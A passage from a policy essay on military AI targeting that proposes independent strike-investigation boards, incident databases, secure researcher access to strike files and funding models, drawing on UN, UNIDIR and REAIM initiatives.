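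GC REAIM notes that there is little empirical evidence that using AI to identify targets reduces civilian harm. Yet none of its five recommendations is to commission the missing studies.

The ten-step road map by Persi Paoli and colleagues at UNIDIR starts with a UN process on military AI, which could include a mechanism for states to report incidents and near-misses. Under the road map, governments should also keep detailed logs, include technical experts in accident investigations and publish the findings when possible, though the government under investigation would decide when that is.

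Some of this work has begun. States held their first informal UN exchanges on military AI in June 2026, though Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) expects the great powers' reluctance to hinder a permanent forum. The same week, UNIDIR opened a centre on AI and security whose research priorities include AI agents, according to its *A new home for AI governance* (2026). In October, UNIDIR announced a forum on military AI, but its director was vague about what the forum would do, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026).

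The international summits on responsible military AI have also moved towards practical measures. REAIM (2026), the text from February's summit in Spain, invites but does not require states to keep audit trails, report incidents and consider using digital forensics in investigations. States would share information only where "consistent with national security".

### Investigating strikes like air accidents

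After a civil air crash, investigators aim to prevent the next accident rather than to assign blame. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board does this work, and it has been fully independent of the Department of Transportation since 1975. It publishes its findings and makes recommendations, which regulators may reject.

Neither the commission in The Hague nor UNIDIR proposes such a board for military strikes, although Hudson's "civilian stop rule" would rely on independent reviewers. The board would need the power to secure logs within hours, staff who can read the software, and a deadline for publishing its findings. At Minab, it could have established what warnings appeared on the screens and who dismissed them.

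The comparison with aviation has limits because a strike, unlike most crashes, is intentional, and a wrong one may be a crime. If the board promised confidentiality so that staff would speak openly, prosecutors might lose evidence. The US Air Force deals with a similar conflict after serious aircraft accidents by holding two investigations, a confidential one for safety and another whose report it can publish. A strike board could likewise keep its interviews confidential while prosecutors received the logs and questioned witnesses themselves.

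Outside inquiries into air strikes are possible. A Dutch strike on an Islamic State bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, killed dozens of civilians in 2015. An independent commission criticised the defence ministry, but its report came out in January 2025, almost ten years after the strike. Weeks later, the ministry found video of the attack that it had thought was lost. A permanent board could have demanded the video at the start.

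### Incident databases and secure reading rooms

An incident database would collect failures from many armed forces, so that each could avoid repeating the others' mistakes. The commission, UNIDIR and *Trust by Design?* (2025) all support some version of this idea. *Trust by Design?* calls for states, notably the United States and China, to notify each other of incidents and verify claims jointly.

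States would probably report embarrassing failures only if the database hid their identity. NASA has run a similar system for civil aviation since 1976, which removes names and gives people who report their own mistakes some protection from penalties. For targeting, the most useful entries might be near-misses, such as when an officer notices in time that a target is a school, because reporting them doesn't require anyone to admit to a death. But a voluntary database can't show how often a system fails, because if one army files ten reports and another files none, the first may only be more honest.

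Researchers need files on all strikes, including those that went well, to measure how often systems fail. One possible model is the US Census Bureau, which lets approved outsiders work with confidential records in secure rooms and has its staff check every result before it leaves. A military could let cleared researchers read strike files and take out only summary statistics, such as the share of strikes that harmed civilians with and without AI.

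Because the military grants the clearances, it could deny them to critics. It could also delay publication indefinitely. A body outside the ministry should therefore choose the projects, and the security check should have a time limit of perhaps 60 days. Researchers should also be free to say publicly that the military withheld a finding, even if they can't say what it was.

### May the UN's scientific panel study military AI?

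The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) established a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI, but the panel's activities are "limited to the non-military domain". Its preliminary report covers seven areas, none of them military, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The panel could presumably still review research on, for example, how doctors respond to wrong AI advice, and armies could draw their own conclusions from that review.

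GC REAIM supports a similar panel for military AI. But the existing panel only summarises published research, and a military version would have little to summarise until armed forces open their files. It would be more useful once the secure rooms and the strike board are in place.

Its independence would also be hard to protect. Four of the civilian panel's 40 members hold their main posts at big American technology companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reports that the UN has acknowledged conflicts of interest after an investigation found links to donors who had financed AI companies. Governments approve the summaries of the UN's climate panel, which makes the findings harder for them to ignore, but the same rule in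 a military panel would let a state remove evidence about its own forces.

The General Assembly may revisit the civilian panel's terms at its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027, but it looks unlikely to extend them to military uses. The United States opposed even the civilian panel, saying it would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" open to authoritarian influence, according to the Philippine Inquirer. In November 2026 a UN committee approved a draft on the UN's role in discussing civilian AI by only 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026).

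### Who should pay?

None of the four usual ways to fund this research combines independence, access and durability.

| Funder | Independence | Access | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence ministry | Low, since it can stop a project or withhold the results | Best, including officers, files and software | Depends on the minister and the budget |
| Civilian research council | High, though governments may choose the themes | Poor unless the ministry cooperates | Usually a few years per grant |
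| Pooled international fund | Good if no donor can veto a project | Depends on whether donors open their files | Good if donors pay in advance, poor if they pledge each year |
| Private foundation | Depends on where its money comes from | Poor for military files, better for civilians | Can last for decades, but trustees may change their minds |

The Pentagon's 2025 cuts to its civilian-protection staff show how quickly a ministry can end such work. Pooling money from several governments spreads that risk. UNIDIR's new centre has received money from the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, according to ABC News, so it could survive the loss of one of them. But all five have military AI programmes and might all dislike a study that needs their strike files. UN bodies also compete for shrinking donations, the Council on Foreign Relations reports, so annoying any donor is risky.

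Different studies suit different funders. A research council could pay for the officer experiment while the ministry supplied the officers under a written agreement. A foundation with no stake in AI companies could fund interviews with survivors. The strike board and the five-year study of officers need money that no minister can withdraw halfway. An endowment of $50 million earning 4% a year would provide $2 million annually, though a board that investigated many strikes would need more.

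### Secrecy, legitimacy and delay

Secrecy may defeat any such body when it studies current wars, since no researcher can force a powerful state to open its files. But the officer experiment and the survivor interviews need no secret information, and records of old strikes that used retired software are less sensitive than records of new ones. Arms control also has ways to inspect secret sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state may cover sensitive equipment unrelated to chemical weapons while inspectors look at the rest. One willing state would be enough for a first comparison of strikes, although a state that agreed would probably have little to hide.

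Another objection is that this research makes the weapons respectable. An army can point to an ethics study as proof of its good intentions, whatever the study found. REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain*, from the 2024 summit, gives critics some reason for suspicion, since it stresses that efforts on responsible AI "do not hamper" research and development. Researchers can guard against this by including an option without AI in their comparisons and by agreeing beforehand on the result that would lead the army to withdraw the software. If an army refuses to name such a result, researchers have good reason to turn the project down. Someone who thinks the army should not be fighting at all may still refuse to improve its screens, and no study design can answer that objection.

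Campaigners may also fear that states will use research as an excuse to delay regulation. Opponents of a treaty could use the Geneva talks of 2027 and 2028 to ask for more evidence first. The UN's civilian panel has warned that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act, according to Xinhua.

States can regulate and study a problem at the same time. They adopted the Montreal Protocol in 1987, before scientists had settled what caused the Antarctic ozone hole, and required expert assessments at least every four years from 1990. A treaty on autonomous weapons could set limits now and require a review when better data arrive. Negotiators also have little reason to wait for the proposed studies, because most of them concern decision-support systems, which the treaty talks largely leave out.

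### What no study can settle

Some disagreements would remain even if every army released its records. Studies cannot settle whether a person can be wronged without ever noticing, or whether someone must be to blame for a killing when everyone involved took care. They also cannot settle how many civilian lives would have to be saved to outweigh a fighter's claim to have a human decide whether to attack him, or how much an officer must understand for a decision to be her own.

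A funder could still make these disagreements more precise by paying two philosophers who disagree to write a paper together, in which each names a case that would change their mind. Supporters of rival theories of consciousness have tried something similar by agreeing in advance on an experiment. The results, published in 2025, challenged both theories. Philosophers of war could do the same with hypothetical cases about targeting.

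Funders can also widen the range of people who take part in this research. Philosophers in Europe and North America have written much of the literature on dignity, and few of them are likely to face these weapons. Long-term posts at universities in Somalia, Iraq or Pakistan would cost little compared with a weapons programme. Scholars in those posts might raise objections that nobody in The Hague or Geneva has thought of.
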